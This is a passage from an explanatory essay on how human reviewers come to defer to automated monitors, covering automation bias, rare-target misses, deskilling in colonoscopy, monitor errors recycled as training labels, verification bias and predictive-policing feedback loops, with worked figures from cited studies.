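This argument is weakest for the monitor's rare errors. The calculation averages over all unflagged cases, but in the earlier example disguised problems were only a fifth of the total and made up 60% of the monitor's misses. If reviewers knew where the monitor was weak, they could check those cases and defer on the rest. Deferring everywhere because the monitor is better on average removes the second judgement from the cases where it would have helped most.

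People don't always distinguish good advice from bad, even when they easily could. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that was systematically wrong about one type of image. They made errors on that type and almost none on the others. Participants without the AI made fewer errors on the same images, so those with it were following advice that was worse than their own judgement. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues did somewhat better. Inaccurate AI estimates influenced them less than accurate ones, but still influenced them.

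A reviewer's incentives can also differ from the organisation's. Extra checking takes up the reviewer's time, while customers or patients may suffer most of the harm from a missed problem. Deferring to the monitor can therefore make sense for the reviewer even when the organisation would benefit from more checking.

### Trust after a long run of correct verdicts

The experiments on wrong advice lasted a few sessions at most. They show that people defer, but not whether the same people defer more after months with a monitor. The reasons to expect deference to grow come mainly from other research.

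Reviewers defer partly because they learn from experience. Someone who has carefully checked 300 of a monitor's verdicts and found no errors can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, and can reasonably check fewer after that. But a reviewer who no longer checks will still see verdicts that appear correct, and may count them as further evidence that the monitor is reliable.

With the figures used above, the monitor misses a problem about once in every 1,000 cases. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day and judges them all would find one of these misses about every six working days. If the reviewer deferred on 90% of cases, they would find one about every 62 working days. The monitor would seem ten times more reliable although it had not changed, and the reviewer would have even less reason to check. Only complaints, accidents or someone else's audit would correct that impression.

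Parasuraman and Manzey describe a similar process, which they compare to learned carelessness. When people skip a check and see no bad result, they become more willing to skip it again. Noticing a failure reduces their trust, at least for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey also review experiments in which people overseeing an automated system detected its failures less often when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

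But noticing errors doesn't always make people careful. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), a follow-up to the image-classification experiments, 82% of participants who had received no warning said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's advice. Those who reported errors put the AI's error rate at about 20% on average, much as Skitka's students had with their aid. Participants who accepted more of the wrong advice tended to find the AI more helpful and to express more trust in medical AI. Trust may have led them to accept the advice, or they may have come to trust a tool they were already following.

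### Rare problems and tired reviewers

Even a reviewer who never consciously defers may miss more problems once a monitor is in place. People are more likely to overlook what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

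Experienced professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added a set of mammograms to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. They also showed the same set in a laboratory session where half of the images contained cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the laboratory.

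Problems are rarer among the cases a monitor leaves unflagged. In the example above, one case in 100 contains a problem before the monitor sorts them, but only one in 940 unflagged cases does. If the monitor improved and missed 1% of problems instead of 10%, the figure would be about one in 9,400. Because problems are so rare in unflagged cases, the reviewer's miss rate on them is likely to be higher than the 20% measured on a balanced test. If it doubled to 40%, the share of problems that both the monitor and the reviewer miss would rise from 2% to 4%, even if the reviewer didn't defer to the monitor.

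At the same rates, only about 15% of flagged cases contain a real problem. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may learn to dismiss flags while still treating the absence of a flag as reassuring. Deference therefore need not grow equally for flagged and unflagged cases, and a rising rate of overruled flags doesn't show that the reviewer is examining the unflagged ones.

Fatigue and time pressure make a ready-made answer more attractive. Anthropic's testers became less watchful over a session even without a monitor's verdict to rely on. When Rosbach and colleagues put their experts under a ten-second countdown for half of the images, average reliance on the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully). The number of reversals from right to wrong was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 assessments in each case. But in those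 reversals, the experts' estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it.

Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues caution that a countdown differs from the usual time pressure in a hospital, which comes from a long list of cases. Their result supports the idea that pressure increases deference from one hour to the next, but doesn't show whether the increase builds up over months.

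### Loss of skill

Reviewers who let a monitor do the searching may also get worse at searching. This differs from deference because it affects the judgements reviewers still make for themselves. Researchers can measure it only by having reviewers work without the monitor.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

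A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study was observational. The two periods involved different patients, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. A change in workload or in the mix of patients could therefore explain part of the drop. The study also included only 19 doctors, all experienced. Sánchez concludes that studies of this kind do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

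The AI can still be worth using. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also describes, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI assistance and 40.4% without it. A hospital that always had the AI running might accept some loss of unaided skill in return. That loss would matter more if the hospital relied on its doctors to catch what the AI missed, because the AI could not make up for their weaker search.

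*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

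| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed reliably from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the results for the experienced doctors are also consistent with a fall to about 23%, only slightly smaller than the Polish one.

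The two studies don't directly contradict each other. By the end of the Norwegian trial, the doctors had worked without the AI for some time, so they might have regained any lost skill. The Polish doctors performed their unaided examinations at centres that were using the AI routinely. The studies also counted different kinds of growths. Neither study had a comparison group that never used the AI, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase. Together, the studies make loss of skill a plausible risk for reviewers, but its size is uncertain and there is no sign yet that it is inevitable.

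### The irony of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why the risk matters most where automation works best. An operator who seldom controls a plant by hand gets out of practice and loses track of what the plant is doing. Yet the designers depend on that operator to step in when the automatic system cannot cope, which tends to happen in the hardest situations. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, which their successors might never do.

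Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's actions needs to understand the task, follow a multi-step plan and recognise when something looks wrong. Delegating the work gives them less practice at all three. A programmer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language may never acquire the knowledge needed to review the agent's code.

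Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and needs the user to authorise each step, which is much harder to follow in real time. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust to them. Their evidence includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither measures how many errors a reviewer catches after months of practice. The Norwegian trial comes closer, and its result suggests that the risk of Bainbridge's irony depends on the work and the amount of practice.

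If reviewers' skill declines, they have more reason to defer. In the earlier model, complete deference by a reviewer with the final say reduced escapes by 10 percentage points. If the reviewer's own miss rate rose from 20% to 30%, complete deference would reduce escapes by 20 points. It would also leave the reviewer with even less practice.

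## How reviewers' verdicts become distorted training labels

When a reviewer defers to a monitor, the system stores the monitor's verdict as a human label. The engineers who later retrain the monitor cannot tell whether the reviewer investigated for ten minutes or clicked "confirm" after two seconds, so they train the monitor on its own errors as if they were correct human judgments.

Many datasets come from people checking a machine's labels. Of the CT scan datasets reviewed in *State of abdominal CT datasets*, 35% had labels that an AI produced and experts then refined. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and described a general shift from writing labels to checking them. They concluded that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to disagree with it.

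### One click to accept, more work to correct

Accepting a suggestion often takes one click, while correcting it means finding and entering the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work discourages corrections. They gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes language models make on such tables. Some workers, chosen at random, had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect".

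Workers who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more of the supposed AI's errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Overall, 68% of their verdicts were right, compared with 66% for the other workers, and this difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Beck and colleagues describe the workers' tendency to avoid the extra work as weak. The requirement made the labels more like the suggestions without making them less accurate overall. This similarity is the bigger concern if the labels will train the system that made the suggestions.

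The workers' attitudes mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate than those with favourable views, although they also rejected more correct figures. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong.

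Some tools don't let reviewers accept an AI's label with one click. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications that shows reviewers an AI judge's label but makes them choose their own from the full list. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them, so that nobody creates extra work for themselves by objecting.

### The errors that survive review

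Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they needed to understand the accounting rules to see. These rates are rough because the ten tables contained few errors of each type.

Suppose a monitor makes 100 swapped-digit errors and 100 errors that break the accounting rules. At those rates, 18 of the swapped-digit errors and 69 of the rule errors would remain after review. The total number of errors in the labels would fall from 200 to 87, but rule errors would make up 79% of them instead of half. This matters because a model may be largely unaffected by scattered typing mistakes but can learn a consistent misreading of a rule.

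Organisations often ask several reviewers to label each case and use the majority verdict. This works well for errors that most reviewers notice, but it does worse than a single reviewer on errors that most would miss. If each of five reviewers independently had an 82% chance of catching an error, the majority would catch it 96% of the time. If each had a 31% chance, the majority would catch it only 18% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on labelling rare events, warns that a bias labellers share does not average out and can become a bias in the model.

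### Labels that flatter the model

Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show whether suggestions made the labels better or worse overall. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) made that comparison using parsers, which are programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. Two others each corrected a different parser's output without knowing its source.

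Both parsers analysed about 82% of words correctly when scored against labels written from scratch, but 89% and 88% when scored against corrected versions of their own output. Each parser also scored two to three points higher against corrections of the other's output than against the labels written from scratch.

The fifth student compared the versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which, and preferred the one written from scratch 57% to 64% of the time, so the parsers' higher scores came partly from worse labels. But the preference fell to between 52% and 58% where both parsers had made the same choice and a reviewer had approved it, so some of the changes may have corrected human mistakes.

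The effect can be larger when labelling requires interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 online workers to mark the themes in quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, some workers saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when workers had not seen the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they had, depending on how the screen displayed them.

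The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed. The theme of basing decisions on data grew from 4 quotations to 19. The workers did not label faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. Since the task has no agreed right answers, GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that the workers would have overlooked. The higher score can't show whether it did, because the suggestions had influenced the labels used to calculate it.

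### Why agreement is a misleading measure

Agreement between a monitor and a reviewer can rise while the labels get worse. Suppose a monitor is right on 90% of cases, a reviewer judging unaided is right on 95%, and the reviewer's verdict becomes the label. Suppose also that their errors are independent. With only two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right or both are wrong.

| Deference rate | Monitor and reviewer agree | Labels that are correct | Monitor errors confirmed, per 1,000 cases |
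|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 95% | 5 |
| 0.4 | 91.6% | 93% | 43 |
| 0.8 | 97.2% | 91% | 81 |
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100 |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row, but scoring it against the reviewer's labels would show its accuracy rising from 86% to 100% while the share of wrong labels doubled. Agreement between reviewers would also be misleading. Two such reviewers would agree on 90.5% of cases if they judged unaided, and on about 95% if each deferred to the monitor on 80% of cases.

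If the reviewer were right on only 80% of cases unaided, deferring fully to the monitor would raise agreement between the two from 74% to 100% and the share of correct labels from 80% to 90%. Agreement rises whether deference makes the labels better or worse.

Accuracy and shared errors can also rise together. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72% with an AI's help. Their score on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, rose from 68.9% to 90.0%. Yet they followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. The labels these readers produced with the AI would be much better than their unaided labels, but would contain most of the AI's errors.

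*JABER* (2026) warns that quality control can mistake a shared bias for strong evidence. If two judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a verdict they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If the second judge copies the first, their shared verdict is right only 90% of the time. A system that assumes independence might therefore stop collecting opinions too early.

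### When the reference standard is wrong

Scoring labels against a separate reference standard avoids this problem only if the reference doesn't repeat the monitor's errors. Suppose an X-ray shows early disease but a public database labels it healthy. A classifier trained on that database may learn to call such images healthy. If the same database is the reference, a reviewer who accepts the classifier's verdict is marked correct, and one who rightly objects is marked wrong.

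*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) examined how much the choice of reference matters. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with a classifier's help and once without, in sessions four weeks apart. The researchers chose the classifier and images so that its verdicts matched the database labels only 70% of the time. The classifier had been trained on other images from the same database.

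The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the database labels. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently and settled their disagreements. This panel could not clearly classify 23 of the 50 images. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

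The smaller gain came mostly from leaving out the unclear images. On the 27 clear ones, the database labels also showed only a small gain that could be due to chance. The classifier had helped most on the 23 unclear images, where it moved students towards the database's label. The researchers found no significant gain when they kept all 50 images and counted the unclear ones either all as healthy or all as diseased.

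Only two images clearly showed a shared error, in which the database and the classifier both labelled the image healthy but the panel saw disease. The students gave 102 final verdicts on these images, accepting the classifier's answer in 51 and rejecting it in 51. The acceptances were correct by the database labels but wrong by the panel's grades, and the reverse was true of the rejections.

On three other images, the classifier found disease that the panel confirmed but the database did not record. The database labels therefore made 101 justified acceptances look like overreliance. Baltay and colleagues found no sign in this set that the classifier tended to share the database's errors.

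The experiment therefore shows that the choice of reference can change how much AI appears to help, but not that it usually exaggerates the benefit. The students had no medical training, and they would have been right 78% of the time by calling all 27 clear images diseased. The panel is not a reliable reference either, because before discussion its members' exact grades agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

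### How hints can improve labels

Hints from the model helped human moderators in Google's video moderation system. Deodhar and colleagues had one expert and two ordinary moderators review each test video, and used the expert's decision as the reference standard. With graphs of the model's scores beside the video, the ordinary moderators found more of the violating videos and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Replacing the graphs with suggested segments improved their decisions further. Moderators also marked 24% more segments per video and took only 3% longer.

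The moderators accepted 35% of the segments the model suggested, close to the 40% that the system was set to get right, and 56% of the segments they submitted did not overlap with any suggestion. In three policy areas, the models' scores improved by 5% to 9% over three months as the number of labelled violations grew by about 12%. Copied suggestions cannot explain this improvement, because of how the test labels were collected.

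These results leave some doubt about the size of the benefit. An acceptance rate close to the expected precision does not prove that moderators accepted the right segments. Deodhar and colleagues say that the experts looked beyond the hints, which suggests that the experts could see the hints too. The models might have improved more with the same number of labels made without hints.

The type of hint also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to check factual claims on which an AI was unsure. When the AI's verdict was right, showing people its search results and quoted evidence, but not its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to as much as 86%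 when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people were less accurate than they were without help.

In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, the evidence no longer clearly improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. An organisation that tests its hints only when reviewers are new could therefore keep using them after they have become harmful.

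### When correction outweighs contamination

Whether hints improve the labels depends on how many of the monitor's errors reviewers correct and how many of its correct verdicts they overturn. Let e be the monitor's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and o the share of its correct verdicts that they wrongly change. The share of wrong labels after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

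Showing reviewers the monitor's verdicts as hints makes the labels more accurate if reviewers make fewer errors with the hints than without them. Suppose reviewers mislabel 8% of cases unaided and the monitor is wrong on 10%. If reviewers who see the monitor's verdicts correct 60% of its errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct verdicts, 5.8% of labels are wrong, which is better than the unaided 8%. If deference to the monitor reduces the correction rate to 30%, 8.8% of labels are wrong, which is worse than the unaided rate.

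A model trained on conflicting labels for similar cases tends to learn the majority verdict, so a low overall error rate isn't enough if the labels will retrain the monitor. If reviewers correct only 30% of a particular type of error, most labels still repeat the mistake, and the next monitor will probably repeat it too. Reviewers therefore need to correct more than about half of each type of error the monitor could learn to avoid. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study did so easily for swapped digits, but not for errors about accounting rules.

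Directing reviewers towards doubtful cases can raise the correction rate, provided the monitor's uncertainty is a reliable guide. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people checked boxes that a model had drawn on images. Those who saw which boxes were marked as low-uncertainty made fewer changes to them than people who worked without the markings. This saves effort if those boxes are more accurate, but it also makes the model's confident errors less likely to be corrected. The paper therefore recommends rechecking the uncertainty estimates as the model is retrained.

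Reviewers' objections are especially valuable for correcting a monitor. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76. An objection from a single reviewer would be weaker evidence. A reviewer who defers to the monitor raises no objections, so the engineers lose the labels that could have shown them where the monitor was wrong.

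## Cases nobody checks, and the feedback loop in predictive policing

A reviewer who defers to a monitor still gives a verdict on the case, but unflagged cases usually get none. This hides the monitor's misses, as in the earlier example of the 100 dangerous commands, and leaves engineers with few examples of them for training the next version. Police forces face a similar problem when they send patrols to places where earlier patrols found crime. Researchers have studied the problem in policing with simulations, a mathematical model and a field trial.

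### A miss rate that looks too low

Checking a few unflagged cases helps less than one might expect. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer scan. Doctors scan 500 people, then biopsy most of those with abnormal scans but only a tenth of those with normal ones.

| Scan result | People scanned | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
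|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 117 cancers, of which the scan missed 50, or 43%. Verification bias therefore remains even when doctors check some of the normal scans. The bias also makes false alarms look too common, as Pavlou and colleagues explain. Of the biopsied patients without cancer, 42% had an abnormal scan, but the corrected figure is 9%. An organisation that looked only at its reviewed cases might therefore decide that its monitor flags too much and raise the threshold, when the monitor actually misses too many problems.

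The scaling-up follows a method Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It assumes that, among people with the same scan result, chance alone decides who gets a biopsy. But reviewers often open an unflagged case because something about it looked odd. They will find more misses than they would in a random sample, so scaling up their results will overstate the miss rate.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure depends on very few cases. If two of the 40 people with normal scans had turned out to have cancer instead of five, the estimated miss rate would have been 23%. It would have been 13% with one and zero with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening programme of 5,000 people in which doctors checked 10%, mostly those with high scores. The corrected estimate of the test's accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of 100 people in which everyone was checked. They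 found the same weakness in published research. One study of a swab test for cervical cancer reported that, after correction, the test caught every case. Doctors had examined only 122 of the 435 participants, and a single missed case among those 122 would have cut the corrected detection rate to 70%.

Some studies use a weaker check for cases that tested negative. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. The operator of a monitor does much the same by treating an unflagged case as harmless unless somebody complains. Pavlou and colleagues warn that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones makes a test's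 rates of false alarms and missed cases both look lower than they are.

### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Verification bias is closely related to the wider problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a label, so the labelled cases are not a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant.

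In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system would choose borrowers better than its loan officers. It could use repayment records to see who was right when an officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but it had no such record when an officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because the loan was never made.

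Engineers who test a new monitor on old review records have the same difficulty. Reviewers saw only the cases that the old monitor flagged, so the records show whether the new monitor is wrong to pass one of those cases, but not whether it is right to flag a case that the old one passed. If it flags an extra 3% of cases, these could all be real problems or all false alarms, as far as the records show. Engineers who label unreviewed cases harmless will count every newly caught problem as a false alarm, and may reject a better monitor. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the medical equivalent, in which an untested patient's negative label may mean only that nobody did the test.

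Retraining a monitor only on the checked cases can also make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately extreme example. In a version adapted to a monitor, every case is a real problem, but nine in ten are of a common kind and the rest are of a rare kind. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases the scores of the rare kind and lowers those of the common kind by the same amount.

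If every case were labelled, training would set this number to zero, because raising it does more harm than good. But reviewers see only cases that score above a threshold, and once the number is above zero, those are all of the rare kind. Every label then pushes the number up, and the next round of training sets it as high as it can go. This gives the common kind the lowest possible scores, even though the cases themselves have not changed.

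A real monitor has many adjustable numbers and rarely requires such a stark trade-off between one kind of problem and another. The example still shows that training can go in the wrong direction even when every label is correct. Valdrighi and colleagues address this by including the unchecked cases in training and assuming the worst about their labels, within limits the engineers can justify. In a lending simulation, this worked almost as well as having every label. The guarantee weakens as the limits widen, so the method helps least when little is known about the unchecked cases.

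### Drug arrests in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, so that police can send patrols there. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, published its algorithm, which borrows from earthquake research. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same area, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California.

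To judge the algorithm's forecasts, "To Predict and Serve?" used an estimate of drug crime that didn't come from the police. The estimate combined a synthetic population, which matched Oakland's demographics, with a national health survey on drug use. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. In 2010, however, police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in other places.

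Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have marked each part of the city for extra patrols. It mostly picked places where police had already made many arrests. The patrols would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

This first result involved no feedback, since the algorithm only repeated a pattern in its data. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other areas then grew larger than in the first simulation.

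The 20% was an assumption, and the study did not involve actual forecasts given to police, as The Markup (2021) pointed out. The estimates also place drug crimes near the users' homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The group added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates. If patrols find extra crime wherever they go, even records that start out representative will become unrepresentative.

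### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts. Red balls stand for the first district and black balls for the second, and their proportions represent the current estimate of how crime divides between the two. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
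2. Send the officer to the district of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of that colour. If not, leave the urn as it is.

Suppose a visit to the first district has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to the second has an 11% chance. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so the first district should receive 10 of every 21 patrols, or about 48%. In the long run, the model instead sends every patrol to the second district.

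If the urn starts at the correct proportions, the officer visits the first district on 48% of days and finds a crime on a tenth of those visits, or 4.8% of all days. The officer finds a crime in the second district on 5.8% of all days. Only about 45% of the new balls are therefore red, which pulls the urn's red share below 48%. At any lower share, the proportion of red among the new balls is again smaller than in the urn, so the urn's red share keeps falling towards zero.

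The error comes from counting the crimes officers find but not the visits on which they find nothing, so a district with more patrols appears to have more crime. If the two districts had identical crime rates, the final split would depend on luck. Starting from one ball of each colour, every split would be equally likely.

With rates as close as 10% and 11%, the first district's share shrinks extremely slowly. If we again start with one ball of each colour and leave out chance, a rough calculation gives a share of 40% after about 140 finds, 20% after about 5 million and 10% after about 35 billion. Over any realistic period, a few lucky finds at the start would matter more than the difference in crime rates.

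The drift is faster when the rates differ more. It is also faster when old records expire, because the urn then holds fewer balls and each new find changes the proportions more. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the first district alone, although its correct share of patrols was 56.7%. Engineers who retrain a monitor only on recent labels also discard old evidence, so they have reason to expect faster drift.

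### Adding residents' reports

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn every day for both districts, and assumed that they reflect the true crime rates. Let s be the first district's correct share of patrols, and let κ measure how strongly reports count against the feedback:

κ = (weight on reports × sum of the two reporting rates) ÷ (weight on finds × difference between the two discovery rates)

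The two weights add up to 1, and the difference is the second district's rate minus the first's. The first district's long-run share of patrols is then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ]

With rates of 10% and 11% and a weight of 5% on reports, κ is about 1.1 and x is about 29%. The table gives the results for other weights.

| Weight on reports | First district's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
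| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% (correct) |

A small weight on evidence from outside the loop prevents the worst outcome, and a weight of 20% removes most of the error. But reports work less well when the districts differ more, which is also when sending patrols to the right place matters most. If the rates were 5% and 15%, the first district should receive 25% of patrols. It would receive 18% with half the weight on reports, and about 2% with only 5% of the weight on reports.

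### Discounting finds from places visited often

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. After the officer finds a crime, their procedure draws a second ball and records the find only if the two balls have different colours. Finds from the district that gets most of the patrols are then the most likely to be thrown away.

Suppose both districts have a 10% crime rate but the first receives 90 of 100 patrols. The officer finds about nine crimes there and one in the second district. The correction discards 90% of the records of crimes found in the first district and 10% of those from the second, leaving an average of 0.9 from each. The remaining records correctly show equal crime rates, but more than 80% of the records have been discarded. Another version would keep every record but give it less weight the more often police visit the district. Residents' reports don't need this correction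 because they don't depend on where the officer went.

When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm in simulations of Oakland, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct split. Without it, they varied widely from run to run and didn't settle on that split. The correction only filters the algorithm's input, so police could use it without access to the vendor's software. But the tests covered only two districts at a time and assumed that both finds and reports follow the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues say the correction might fail without that assumption.

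### When reports are uneven

PredPol says it uses neither arrests nor drug offences in its forecasts, and another developer says it relies on crimes reported by victims. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examined whether forecasts can safely rely on such reports. They simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey in which the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. A model similar to PredPol's then picked the 50 square kilometres with the highest predicted crime each day.

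Usaquén had the highest share of crime victims in the survey and the lowest reporting rate. The model, trained only on reported crimes, picked about a fifth as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims went to the police, it picked 26% too many. An area in one low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much crime as an area in Kennedy for the model to mark it as a hot spot.

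This simulation had no feedback from patrols, so uneven reporting was enough to cause the error. Akpinar and colleagues then divided each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots per district more accurate, but the model still often chose the wrong places within a district. Police would also rarely know the reporting rates needed for this correction. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests comparing a district's reports with those from similar districts. That can reveal an unusual pattern but not how much crime is missing from the reports.

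### The loop without the software, and a field trial

If the loop comes from adding the crimes officers find to the records, it should also appear with simpler methods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police map where recorded crimes cluster. The simulation replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore under eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, and detected crimes were added to the data for the next day's patrols.

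With PredPol, the distribution of patrols across neighbourhoods became less fair over time in all eight scenarios. With a hot-spot map of the past month's crimes, this happened in six scenarios, and with a map of a longer period, in three. But PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven scenarios, and had the smallest racial gap in five or six, depending on the measure. Going back to the older hot-spot method would therefore not have removed the feedback loop, and might have made patrols less fair at first.

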